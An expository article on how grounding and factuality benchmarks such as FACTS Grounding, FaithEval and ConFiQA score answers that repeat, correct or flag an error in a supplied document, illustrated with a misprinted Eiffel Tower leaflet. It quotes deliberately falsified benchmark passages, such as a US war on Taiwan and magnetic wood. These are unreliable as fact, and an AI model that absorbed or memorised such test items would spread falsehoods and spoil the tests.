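# How grounding and factuality benchmarks give opposite scores to answers that follow an erroneous source

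## What it means for an answer to be right when the document is wrong

A language model is a program that writes text, and its built-in knowledge of the world comes from the text its developers trained it on. That knowledge has gaps and ends at some date, so people often give the model a document along with their question, such as a contract or a set of lab results. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds relevant passages in a collection and adds them to the model's input, and the model uses them to write its answer. Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023), in *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, describe this as one of the most promising ways to keep a model up to date. The source document is the text supplied with the question, whether it comes from a user or a search system.

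Researchers test how well models handle such documents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. When the expected answer is a name or a date, a short program can compare the model's output with an answer key. Longer answers need a reader. Human readers are slow and expensive, so researchers now often use a judge model, a second language model that grades answers according to written instructions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi et al., 2025) uses judge models to score all four of its benchmarks.

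A judge model applies whatever standard its instructions contain. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), for instance, the judge is told to mark any substantive claim that the supplied context cannot support, even if the claim might be true. Judge models also make mistakes. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Truly Ground?* (2023), Lee, Joo and colleagues had GPT-4 decide whether a text contained a given fact. The correlation between its verdicts and human ones was 78.7, compared with 88.6 between humans.

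### Grounding and factuality

An answer is grounded when the source document supports every claim in it. It is factual when its claims are true, whether or not the document supports them.

An answer can be grounded or true without being both. Monea and colleagues use a passage that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A model that reads it and answers "Rome" gives a grounded but false answer. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark for summaries, provides an example of the opposite case. If a passage states that water has a smell, then "water is odorless" is true but contradicts the passage.

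Researchers differ on how much grounding requires. Lee and colleagues require a model to use all the necessary information in the document and add nothing from elsewhere. In their example, a personnel department gives a model an applicant's résumé and asks about the applicant's qualifications. Leaving out a qualification undersells the applicant, while adding something the model learned in training oversells them, which disadvantages the other applicants. The ban on outside knowledge makes sense there. It is more of a problem when the document is wrong, because exposing the error usually requires outside knowledge.

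Papers on this subject use terms inconsistently. Many call grounding "faithfulness" or "context-faithfulness", and "hallucination" can mean a false claim or merely an unsupported one. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the lack of agreed definitions as an obstacle to benchmarking. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) defines faithfulness as alignment with "the ground truth or source material", but this definition doesn't settle what to do when the two disagree. Cheng and colleagues use "factuality" for both properties, distinguishing factuality with respect to a given context from factuality with respect to world knowledge. Readers therefore have to check which of the two a "factuality score" measures.

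### The leaflet

Suppose a tourist leaflet says that construction of the Eiffel Tower finished in 1899. It actually finished in March 1889. A visitor gives the leaflet to a model and asks when construction finished. Suppose also that the model would have answered 1889 without the leaflet.

The leaflet is an erroneous source, meaning a document with a false statement that bears on the question. The model could reply in at least five ways.

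| Kind of answer | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Silent following | "Construction of the Eiffel Tower finished in 1899." |
| Attributed following | "According to the leaflet, construction of the Eiffel Tower finished in 1899." |
| Silent correction | "Construction of the Eiffel Tower finished in 1889." |
| Flagged answer | "The leaflet gives 1899, but that conflicts with what I know: construction finished in 1889." |
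| General caution | "Construction of the Eiffel Tower finished in 1899. It is worth checking this date against another source." |

Silent following and attributed following give the visitor the same wrong year. The attributed version is still a true statement about the leaflet, and a careful reader might notice that it doesn't confirm the year itself. Silent correction gives the right year, but a visitor holding the leaflet can't tell whether the model corrected it or misread it. General caution sounds more responsible than it is, because the same advice would fit a leaflet with no mistakes and so provides no information about this one. The flagged answer gives the visitor both years and points out that they disagree.

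Models sometimes correct a source's errors silently even when told not to. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) gave models structured data containing deliberate errors and told them to use only those data and keep every value exactly. One record dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but Llama4-Scout wrote 1620, the actual year.

To correct or flag the leaflet, the model needs its own knowledge, which is what it can answer without any document. Papers call this parametric knowledge, after the parameters, the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between the source document and the model's own knowledge. The surveys that *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (2026) cites call this a context-memory conflict and distinguish it from contradictions between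 documents or within the model's own knowledge.

An erroneous source doesn't always produce a knowledge conflict. If the model never learned when construction finished, it has nothing to compare with the leaflet's wrong date. A conflict can also arise when the document is right, for example when it reports an election held after the model's training ended. The model encounters the same kind of disagreement whether its memory is outdated or the leaflet is misprinted, so it has to use other clues to determine which to rely on. A flag can therefore be mistaken, and a flagged answer states what the model treats as true, which may be false.

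### Where the distinction came from

The distinction between faithfulness and factuality grew out of work on automatic summarisation. *Faithful to the Original* (2017) addressed what it called the faithfulness problem, in which summarisers produced content that conflicted with the source text. Its remedy was to extract descriptions of facts from the source sentence and have the system write from both the descriptions and the sentence. A "fact" here was whatever the source sentence stated. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) later observed that factuality and faithfulness are the same property if the source is taken as the fact, but different properties if world knowledge is.

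*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) measured separately whether summaries were supported by their source and whether they were true. The study used 500 BBC news articles, each with five one-sentence summaries, four by neural systems and one by a journalist. Three annotators per summary marked every stretch of text that the article did not support. In a second round, annotators who could consult Wikipedia and Google Search judged whether each of the 1,869 machine-written summaries with at least one such mark was true. For the best system, 26.9% of summaries were faithful to the article, and another 7.8% contained unsupported material that all three annotators judged factual. For example, an article about a London mayoral election never gave the year, but a summary correctly added "2016".

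Maynez and colleagues could not have found summaries that faithfully repeat an article's mistake, because they checked only the unfaithful summaries for truth and counted every faithful one towards their combined total of faithful or factual summaries. Their annotators also had to treat a summary that contradicted its article as not factual, so they would have marked a summary that corrected an article's mistake as false. This probably did little harm with BBC articles. Maynez and colleagues were the first to separate faithfulness from factuality on a large scale, but they still assumed that the source was correct.

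Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) made that assumption explicit in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. They wanted to test attribution, the accurate use of source documents to support generated text. Under their test, a statement *s* is attributable to a piece of source text *P* if an ordinary hearer would affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". For example, if a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album, a hearer can do the subtraction and affirm that, according to the passage, he was 25 when the album came out. The model's answer need not contain the words "according to". Rashkin and colleagues avoid absolute judgements of factuality, assume that the source is a reference, and leave its quality to other measures.

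Honovich and colleagues (2022) defend the same restraint in *TRUE*, their comparison of automatic methods for checking a text against its source, which also leaves real-world correctness aside. They argue that judgments of real-world truth depend on the judge's knowledge, values and beliefs, whereas agreement between two texts is better defined. That argument has some force for a disputed political claim, but very little for the year a tower was finished.

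In question answering, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, went a step further and falsified the documents on purpose. Their procedure starts from a question *q*, its answer *a* and a passage *c* that contains the answer. It replaces *a* throughout the passage with another name *a′*, and *a′* becomes the answer in the key. One passage about the First World War then had the United States declare war on Taiwan in April 1917, and the correct answer to "Who did US fight in world war 1?" was now Taiwan. The researchers looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly from the original passage, and computed a memorization ratio

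$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of answers that keep the original name and $p_s$ the share that adopt the substitute. If a model kept "Germany" in 20 cases of 100 and switched to the substitute in 60, the ratio would be 0.25, and the other 20 answers would drop out of it.

Longpre and colleagues wanted a low ratio because facts change and a retrieved passage may be newer than the model's training data. That is a sound reason to follow a document when it contains an update. But their substitutions are false, and the score gives the same result for a model that resists a falsehood as for one that ignores an update. They conceded that a model may have good reason to doubt the text when the replacements are nonsensical, as in a passage where the United Nations guards the gates of heaven.

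### Why correct documents hide the difference

If everything in a document is true, whatever follows from it is also true, so a grounded answer is also factual. The reverse is not always true, because a model can add a true statement that the document never mentions, like the "2016" in the election summary. But for a short question whose answer is in the document, the true answer and the supported answer are the same. If the leaflet had read 1889, silent following and silent correction would have produced the same sentence.

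A test set of accurate documents can show how often models add unsupported claims, true or false, but not how they handle false statements in the source, because the documents contain none. A correct answer also doesn't show where the model got it. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) makes this point about geographic questions, where a model can ignore the supplied text and still happen to be right.

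Monea and colleagues wrote false passages to separate answers drawn from the passage from answers drawn from the model's own knowledge, and had models choose between the passage's answer and the true one. On the simpler version of the test, without an instruction to rely on the passage, Mistral 7B, a small open model, chose the passage's answer 90% of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo chose it 1% of the time. If the passages had been true, both answers would have been the same, and the scores would not have shown this difference of 89 percentage points.

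Scoring faithfulness and correctness separately does not by itself solve the problem. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question-answering systems for companies, reports the two separately, but its explanation of how a faithful response can be incorrect mentions partial support and missing evidence, not false evidence. Cheng and colleagues publish one score for grounding in documents and another for questions that models answer from memory. The two scores differ widely, with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 69.9% on grounding and 30.7% from memory, and OpenAI's o3 at 36.2% and 57.1%. But only the grounding questions come with a document, so no answer has to be both faithful to a document and correct from memory.

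## How grounding benchmarks score an answer that repeats a document's error

The grounding questions on the FACTS Leaderboard come from an older benchmark, FACTS Grounding, which is meant to measure how accurately models ground their answers in supplied material and avoid hallucinations (Google DeepMind, *FACTS Grounding*, 2024). *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring in detail and includes the instructions given to the judge models, so anyone can work out how an answer about the misprinted leaflet ought to score.

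### What the model receives

Each of the 1,719 examples consists of a system instruction (which comes before the user's message), a document and a user request. Hired raters took the documents from the web and wrote the requests. The longest documents run to about 20,000 words, but most are far shorter. Medicine accounts for 29% of the examples and law for 22.3%, and the rest come from technology, finance and retail. In one example the document is a study of pregnancy in women over 40, and the user wants a summary of the complications.

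The wording of the system instruction varies, but every version restricts the model to the document. A typical one reads "Answer the question using only the information provided in the context." A fair defence of penalising outside information is that using it violates an explicit instruction.

Jacovi and colleagues also discuss the possibility that models have already seen these web documents in training. They reply that the benchmark measures whether a model can answer from the document alone. The model must not bring in external knowledge, they write, "even if conflicting with the context document". If the leaflet gives 1899 and the model learned 1889 in training, it is supposed to answer 1899 and leave out 1889.

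They did not choose the documents for containing errors. They reviewed every example by hand and removed creative-writing tasks, requests that needed expertise or mathematics, and unreadable scans, but they don't describe checking whether the documents were true or report how many contain mistakes. A collection of web pages this size probably contains some. But if only a few of the requests involve a mistake, the way a model handles mistakes barely affects its published score. We can therefore work out from the scoring rule how an answer based on an erroneous source would score, but we can't learn much from the leaderboard about how often such answers occur.

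### From sentences to a score

The judges first check whether an answer is eligible. Without this check, a model could score well by saying almost nothing, because a vague answer makes few claims that could be ungrounded. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell and learns only that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". Each judge lists the instructions in the user's request, compares the answer with a baseline answer, and reports no issues, minor issues or major issues. An answer is ineligible only if all three judges report major issues. The prompt for this check leaves out the document, because that version agreed better with human ratings. All five answers to the leaflet question give the visitor a year, so all five should be eligible.

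The next step is the grounding check. Under the main judge prompt, the judge must label every sentence. The prompt illustrates the labels with a two-sentence document: apples are red fruits, and bananas are yellow fruits.

| Label | When it applies | Example from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The document entails the sentence | "Apples are red." |
| Contradictory | The document shows the sentence to be false | "Bananas are green." |
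| Unsupported | The document does not entail the sentence | "Bananas are cheaper than apples." |
| No attribution required | The sentence is an opinion, greeting, question or disclaimer | "Enjoy your fruit!" |

To choose "supported" or "contradictory", the judge has to quote the passage that justifies the label. If it can't find indisputable evidence either way, it must choose "unsupported". The prompt also includes the instruction "You should not employ world knowledge unless it is truly trivial."

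An answer fails if even one sentence is unsupported or contradictory. A summary with thirty supported sentences and one unsupported sentence gets the same score as a summary with no supported sentences.

The first version of the benchmark used three judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and averaged their verdicts. Let $g_{ij}$ be 1 if judge $j$ finds every sentence of answer $i$ acceptable and 0 otherwise, and let $e_i$ be 0 if the answer is ineligible and 1 otherwise. Over $N$ examples the score is

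$$S = \frac{1}{3N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{3} e_i\, g_{ij}$$

so an answer that satisfies two judges out of three earns two-thirds of a point. Jacovi and colleagues used several judges because models tend to favour their own output, here by 3.23% on average. The judges also differed a good deal in severity. On the public examples, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 70.2% with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge and 49.8% with GPT-4o.

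Some of that difference may come from the judges themselves, and some from how each one responds to its prompt. Jacovi and colleagues tested seven prompts on each judge and kept the one that agreed best with human labels. For Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, they kept the four-label prompt. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they kept a simpler prompt that has the judge mark each sentence "Accurate" or "Inaccurate". A sentence is "Inaccurate" if it contradicts the document or cannot be verified from it, with no exception for greetings or disclaimers.

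### Two answers to the leaflet question

Jacovi and colleagues do not report testing answers that flag an error in the source, so the verdicts in this part are interpretations of the published prompts, not measured results.

The flagged answer was "The leaflet gives 1899, but that conflicts with what I know: construction finished in 1889." A judge with the four-label prompt compares this sentence with the leaflet and has to give one label to a sentence whose first half is supported and whose second half is contradicted. "Contradictory" seems the natural choice, and a judge unsure how to label the mixture would choose "unsupported". The answer fails either way. Splitting it into two sentences wouldn't help, because the second would still fail, and one failed sentence is enough to fail the answer. Claude's simpler prompt gives the same result, so on a plain reading the flagged answer gets no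 credit from any of the three judges.

A judge's background knowledge might well include the tower's completion date, 1889, but the judge is instructed to ignore such knowledge unless it is trivial. Even if the judge classed the date as trivial, the leaflet contains no passage it could quote to support that date.

General caution scores much better. The leaflet has a passage supporting "Construction of the Eiffel Tower finished in 1899". "It is worth checking this date against another source" is advice, and the closest label for it is the one for disclaimers and other sentences that need no attribution. The answer should therefore pass with Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Claude's prompt is less clear. Nothing in the leaflet supports the claim that its date is worth checking, and a judge that applies the prompt literally could mark the advice "Inaccurate". So general caution would score at least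 two-thirds of a point, even though the answer gives the visitor the wrong year. Silent following, which gives the same date without the advice, should get full marks from all three judges.

The flagged answer's score is somewhat uncertain, because opinions need no attribution and a judge could treat "that conflicts with what I know" as a remark about the model rather than a claim about the tower. A vaguer flag such as "The leaflet gives 1899, which I doubt" might pass for the same reason. If so, a model can express doubt without losing the point, but loses it if it adds the year the visitor needs.

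The outcome would also change if the leaflet contradicted itself, for example by giving the year as 1889 on its back page. The model could then report both years and point out the contradiction, and a judge could find a passage to support every sentence. The scoring therefore allows a model to flag an error that is evident from the document, but penalises a flag that relies on outside knowledge, which is the only way to identify the error in a short leaflet with one wrong date.

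### How closely the judges match human raters

These readings assume that the judges do what their prompts ask, and they often don't. Jacovi and colleagues tested them on 402 answers that people had already labelled. About 87% of those answers were grounded, so a judge that simply passed everything would have been right 87% of the time. To avoid rewarding that, the researchers chose prompts by a measure called macro-F1. For the grounded answers, precision $P$ is the share of the judge's passes that people also passed, recall $R$ is the share of people's passes that the judge also passed, and

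$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

combines them. The same calculation for the ungrounded answers gives a second $F_1$, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. The judge that passes everything gets about 93 on the first and 0 on the second, or 46.5 overall. With their best prompts, the three judges scored between 69.68 and 71.47.

| Judge in version 1 | Macro-F1 | Ungrounded answers it passed | Grounded answers it failed |
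|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71.47 | 56.45% | 5.23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.24 | 45.16% | 11.34% |
| GPT-4o | 69.68 | 32.26% | 17.15% |

As a judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed more than half of the answers that people had found ungrounded. It would presumably pass some flagged answers too, but only through the same leniency that leads it to pass invented claims. The validation figures don't show how often it would do so, because they aren't broken down by the kind of ungrounded claim. A judge's own knowledge of the subject may also affect its verdict.

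In December 2025, Cheng and colleagues replaced the judges and kept the documents and requests. Version 2 uses two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, with a prompt that they call "slightly modified" but do not print. As they describe it, the rule is still that an answer fails if any claim that needs grounding lacks it, so the reading of the flagged answer still applies. The reading of general caution is less certain, because the new prompt may no longer exempt disclaimers.

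The new prompt made GPT-5 much stricter. In a fresh set of 320 labelled answers, GPT-5 accepted 93% of the answers that people considered grounded with the old prompt and 73% with the new one. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that it also accepted 49 of the 68 ungrounded answers with the old prompt and 22 with the new one. Gemini 2.5 Flash with the new prompt still accepted 35. The two chosen judges had macro-F1 scores of 65.33 and 65.18, compared with 64.87 for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the old prompt, but a gap that small means little with only 320 answers. The evidence that the new judges are better than the old ones is stronger, since GPT-4o scored 59.73 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 56.89 on the same answers.

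Scores from the two versions aren't comparable. In the first paper, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, with 83.6%. In Cheng and colleagues' table for version 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro led on grounding with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). o4-mini came last with 29.3%. Kaggle, Google's platform for machine-learning competitions, runs the evaluations and updates the leaderboard. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, a newsletter that tracks such leaderboards, listed GPT-5.2 first on 25 March 2026, with 76.17%. The suite's overall score, the FACTS Score, averages grounding with three other benchmarks. None of these scores is reported separately for accurate and erroneous documents.

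### Other ways to measure grounding

Lee and colleagues define grounding more strictly, also counting omissions against a model, but their scoring is more forgiving. They split the document and the answer into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information. For example, "Napoleon is a French general" becomes "Napoleon is French" and "Napoleon is a general". Precision is the share of the answer's facts that appear in the document, recall is the share of the necessary facts that appear in the answer, and the grounding score is the $F_1$ of the two.

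Take the flagged answer again, and suppose it splits into two facts, that the leaflet gives 1899 and that construction finished in 1889. The leaflet supports the first and not the second, so precision is ½. The answer does report the one fact that the question calls for, so recall is 1, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \tfrac12 \times 1}{\tfrac12 + 1} = \frac23$$

An answer that silently repeats the leaflet's error scores 1, and one that silently corrects it scores 0 because its only fact is missing from the leaflet. These scores are again an interpretation of the method, and splitting the flagged answer into facts differently would change its score. They suggest that the flagged answer fails completely in FACTS Grounding partly because of the all-or-nothing rule. A score that counts facts still puts the flagged answer below the one that repeats the error, but above the one that silently corrects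 it.

Lee and colleagues also had annotators alter well-known facts in their documents, to test whether models were answering from the text or from memory. Across models, grounding scores were 4.7 points lower on average with the altered documents. GPT-3.5-instruct dropped from 65.7 to 60.3, while the largest TÜLU 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, rose from 61.9 to 62.4. Lee and colleagues suspect that the overall fall came from conflicts between the text and what the models had learned in training. If they are right, models may have lost some of those points by giving the true fact, which lowers the score just as an invented one does.

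Vectara's hallucination leaderboard covers a narrower task than FACTS Grounding. Jacovi and colleagues cite Vectara's work as an example of evaluation on summarisation alone, and they built FACTS Grounding partly to include other kinds of request. An error in the source matters less in a summary. A summary of the leaflet that includes "1899" correctly reports what the leaflet contains, even though the year is wrong, but the visitor who asks when construction finished needs the right year. A check against the source scores both answers the same way, so it is better suited to summaries.

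Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* documents a commercial service that compares a text with up to 200 reference passages, which it calls "facts", and returns a support score from 0 to 1. The score is roughly the fraction of claims that the passages support. Each sentence counts as one claim, and a partly supported sentence counts as ungrounded. In one example, the passages say that James Cameron directed *Titanic* and that Kate Winslet starred in it. An answer that credits Cameron in one sentence and names "Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" as the stars in the next scores 0.54. The service exempts sentences such as "Here is what I found", much as the FACTS prompt exempts greetings.

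By the same logic, the flagged answer would score close to 0 if written as one sentence, since the leaflet supports only part of it, and around 0.5 if written as two. An answer that silently repeats the leaflet's error should score close to 1. The service takes under half a second, fast enough to check every reply before a chatbot sends it, and Google Cloud suggests using it to filter out replies that probably contain hallucinations. The punctuation could therefore decide which answer the visitor sees. A chatbot with a strict filter could hold back the flagged answer and send the wrong year instead, with a citation to the leaflet. Google Cloud presents these citations as a way for users to tell which parts of a reply are reliable, but this one would accurately identify the source of a wrong year.

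The service also checks attribution. If a Wikipedia passage says that Toronto is the capital of Ontario, then both the bare statement and "Wikipedia cites that Toronto is the capital of Ontario" count as grounded, while a sentence crediting the claim to the Government of Ontario scores lower. An answer that attributes the document's claim therefore scores as well as one that repeats it without attribution, provided that it names the right source.

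### Why the designers exclude outside knowledge

One argument for source-only scoring is that people often supply a document because the model doesn't know what is in it. Lee and colleagues mention private information, terms that only one company uses, and facts that change over time, and they note that retraining a model for every such document is impractical. A model usually has no knowledge to check a private contract against, so banning outside knowledge does little harm there. When the document is newer than the model's knowledge, such as a leaflet with this year's opening hours, the ban keeps outdated information out of the answer.

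Answers that use only the source are also easy to audit. The FACTS judge has to quote a passage before it can label a sentence "supported", and anyone with the same document can repeat the check without deciding whether the passage is true. This is a good reason to keep the document's claims separate from the model's. An answer that reports the document's claim and flags the error already does so, which makes this a much stronger argument against correcting the error silently than against flagging it.

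Lee and colleagues go further and claim that users could trust a well-grounded model's answers without checking them. That holds only if the document is accurate. They also propose that a company could supply text about a product so that the model mentions it favourably. The company would be pleased with a model that never departs from its text, but a customer might prefer one that sometimes does.

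The strongest reason for judging answers only against the source is that a model free to correct the leaflet's date is also free to "correct" a drug dose that was right, and both corrections can sound equally confident. To accept the first and reject the second, a judge would have to check whether each sentence is true, in answers that may run to several paragraphs. A source-only judge rejects both without checking, so it loses the true corrections along with the false ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often documents are wrong and how often models are wrong when they contradict them, and FACTS Grounding measures neither.

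## Benchmarks that plant errors and reward following them

Any mistake in a FACTS Grounding document is accidental. Other benchmark designers deliberately write false statements (planted errors) into the documents, so every item built this way contains one. Papers call the altered document a counterfactual context.

Researchers plant errors because a model could answer correctly about an accurate document either by reading it or from memory. Well-known test sets make this problem worse, since the model may have seen the questions and answers in training. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason for rewriting familiar passages to support new answers.

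An error planted in a document shows whether a model answers from the document or from memory. The benchmarks in this section reward answers that follow the document, while others plant errors in much the same way and reward models for resisting them.

### Two ways to build an item

The older method swaps one name for another, as in the example where the United States declared war on Taiwan. Longpre and colleagues automated it with software that finds questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place. The substitute is usually another answer of the same type, drawn at random from the same question set. Human graders found the substitute grammatical in 84% of these passages and identified it as the answer to the question in 82%, compared with 98% and 91% for the original answers in unaltered passages.

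A substitute answer can be of the right type and still make no sense. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) gives the example of a question about who the Lions, an American football team, played on Thanksgiving, where the substitute was "Heartbreak Hotel". Models went back to the original answer more often when the substitutes were more sensible, which is surprising because absurd substitutes would seem easier to reject. The choice of substitute therefore affects how faithful a model appears.

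The newer method has a language model write a whole passage in support of the false answer. One FaithEval question asks why a tree branch floats on water, and the planted answer is that wood is magnetic. The passage cites centuries of scientific observations and the practices of early Scandinavian shipbuilders. Swapping a name leaves the rest of a passage unchanged, so other details may reveal the error. A passage written to support the false answer can leave those details out, and FaithEval required that this one never mention buoyancy.

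### FaithEval

FaithEval has about 4,900 questions in three tasks.

| Task | What the documents contain | Answer that scores | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | Related details, but not the answer | "unknown" | 2,400 |
| Inconsistent | Passages that support different answers | "conflict" | 1,500 |
| Counterfactual | A passage that supports a false answer | The false answer | 1,000 |

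For the first two tasks, Ming and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite passages from ten existing question-answering datasets. The counterfactual questions come from ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school multiple-choice science questions without passages. In one question, the force pushing a shopping cart increases, and the options are that the cart's acceleration decreases, increases or stays the same. For each question the researchers chose a wrong option at random, and GPT-4o wrote several paragraphs of evidence for it.

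A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then checked that each passage supported the new answer and no other. Three crowd workers also judged every inconsistent item, and the researchers kept those that a majority approved. For the unanswerable items, the workers agreed more than 98% of the time. The check on the counterfactual items was lighter. A program looked for the words of the planted answer in the passage, and in a pilot study its results had matched human judgments almost perfectly.

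All three tasks include the instruction "Please respond with the exact answer, using only the information provided in the context." The first two also include instructions on when to answer "unknown" or "conflict". The counterfactual task has no extra instruction. An answer counts as correct if it mentions the expected answer. For "unknown" and "conflict", a looser version of the scoring also accepts phrases such as "no information" or "two answers".

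GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly without any passage. With the false passages, it gave the planted answer 47.5% of the time. People found the planted answer with 95% accuracy on a held-out subset. Ming and colleagues conclude that models fall well short of humans in faithfulness.

The ranking of the 18 models also changed. When the models received false passages instead of none, GPT-4o fell from first to 17th, GPT-4 Turbo fell from second to 18th, and Mistral 7B rose from 18th to third. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) lists each model's counterfactual scores, which look different when compared with the scores on the other two tasks.

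| Model | Gave the planted answer | Reported a conflict between passages | Said "unknown" when the answer was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 75.7% | 2.6% | 6.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.9% | 94.4% | 62.1% |
| Command R+ | 73.6% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4o | 47.5% | 93.2% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 41.2% | 85.5% | 46.8% |

Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, followed planted errors more often than any other model tested. It also almost never detected contradictions between two passages, and it usually gave an answer when the passage didn't contain one. Its top score seems to reflect a tendency to use whatever is in the text more than careful reading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well on all three tasks, so a model can follow a false passage when instructed to and still detect contradictions.

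All of these models date from September 2024 or earlier. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) still uses FaithEval to evaluate a model that Thomson Reuters built for legal, tax and news work, but only the 3,900 unanswerable and inconsistent questions. Nobody seems to have published counterfactual scores for the leading models of 2025 and 2026. The nearest evidence is a single example in which Llama4-Scout silently corrected the date of the Battle of White Mountain, which is too little to show whether GPT-4o's 47.5% is still typical of leading models.

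### What else could explain the fall

"A lack of faithfulness", as Ming and colleagues use the phrase, means that the answers didn't match the passages. It doesn't say why.

Poor passages don't seem to explain the gap for most models. Only 68.9% of the counterfactual passages contained the planted answer's exact wording, so a model might have had to infer the answer from the rest. But most models showed the same large gap on the passages that did contain the wording, and the human score of 95% also suggests that the passages were clear enough.

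Ming and colleagues' inconsistent task provides evidence that models have no general difficulty reading invented text. Each item pairs an original passage with a fabricated one, and most models did no worse when they saw the fabricated passage alone than with the original. Command R scored 88% on the fabricated passages and 81% on the originals. Most of those questions are about details that a model could hardly know in advance, such as who bought the remaining packages available to broadcasters. Models therefore have trouble with fabricated text when it contradicts something they know, but follow it readily otherwise.

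GPT-4o failed to give the planted answer on 52.5% of the questions, and without a passage it had been wrong on only 3.7%. So, as a rough lower bound, on 48.8% of the questions it had answered correctly without a passage and didn't give the planted answer when shown one. It may have answered from memory without using the passage, or it may have processed the passage and rejected it as false. Both get a score of zero. GPT-4o's 93.2% on conflicts between passages shows that it can compare texts closely, which makes the second explanation plausible, but an accuracy score can't confirm it.

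The format may also have lowered the score. The options include the true answer, and the prompt asks for an exact answer with no explanation. A model that detects the error can repeat it or pick the true option, but it has hardly any room to say that the passage and the true answer conflict.

If a model did write a longer reply, such as "The passage says that wood is magnetic, but that is false", the matching rule, read literally, would give it full credit because it mentions the planted answer. The results would not distinguish this reply, which flags the error, from one that silently follows the passage.

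Ming and colleagues still have a point about following instructions. They prompted GPT-4o to use only the passage, and about half the time it didn't give the passage's answer. Someone who wants to know what a document claims, perhaps to check it, needs a model that can report the claim without silently replacing it.

### A conflict counts only between documents

If the visitor supplies both the misprinted leaflet and a guidebook that gives 1889, the right answer under FaithEval's rules for inconsistent documents is "conflict". Without the guidebook, the case resembles the counterfactual task, where the right answer is 1899. "Conflict" then gets no credit, even though the leaflet is still wrong and the model can still produce 1889 without the leaflet.

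The counterfactual task is the one where a model loses the point for using its own knowledge, even though that knowledge is more likely to be right here than in the other two tasks. Ming and colleagues chose ARC-Challenge for its universal scientific principles, whose answers don't depend on context. Anyone can check a disagreement between two documents by reading them, whereas a model's memory may be out of date. That is a reasonable argument for treating the two situations differently, but it fits this task poorly because principles such as the relation between force and acceleration don't go out of date.

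The rule also fits badly with Ming and colleagues' reasons for building the benchmark. They point out that documents on the internet vary in credibility and that search systems may retrieve fabricated claims. A person would be better off with a warning about such a claim than with an accurate repetition of it.

Chen and colleagues make a similar distinction in ContractScrub, a test of contract review. Nine experienced lawyers marked the drafting errors in 44 contracts and inserted more, and a model earns credit for finding them. The errors, which include undefined terms and wrong cross-references, can all be identified from the contract itself, without outside legal standards. The main measure is the share of errors found, because "a flagged issue is cheap to dismiss and a missed one is not".

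FaithEval's results suggest that asking models to flag conflicts can lower their accuracy when there are none. Ming and colleagues gave the conflict instruction, along with normal, consistent passages, to the two models that were best at spotting conflicts. Averaged over ten datasets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90% to 85%, and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%. The effect varied by dataset. Claude lost ten points on DROP but gained two on SQuAD, both reading-comprehension tests.

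Ming and colleagues call this sycophancy, meaning that the models adjusted their answers to what the prompt led them to expect. Some of the lost points probably came from false alarms, where a model flagged a correct document, but the accuracy figures don't show how many. A test made up entirely of erroneous documents would not reveal false alarms, because it has no correct documents to flag.

### ConFiQA

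In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) went back to swapping names to build their benchmark, ConFiQA. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database with entries such as "Bobby Moore, country of citizenship, United Kingdom", and chose popular subjects so that models would remember the facts well. GPT-4 wrote a true description of each subject, and the researchers then replaced the relevant name and its variants. They started from true text because a model asked to write a false description may ignore or contradict the false fact.

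ConFiQA has three sets of 6,000 questions. In the simplest, QA, each question depends on one fact, which the passage misstates. Questions in the other two sets require a chain of two to four facts. The passage misstates one of these facts in MR (multi-hop reasoning) and all of them in MC (multi-conflicts).

In one MC item, the passage falsely states that Moore, who captained England at football, is an American citizen and that Željko Komšić is president of the United States. The question asks for the head of state of Moore's country of citizenship. The credited answer is Komšić, although the true answer is Charles III. If the passage had changed only Moore's citizenship, as in the MR set, the credited answer would have been the real American president.

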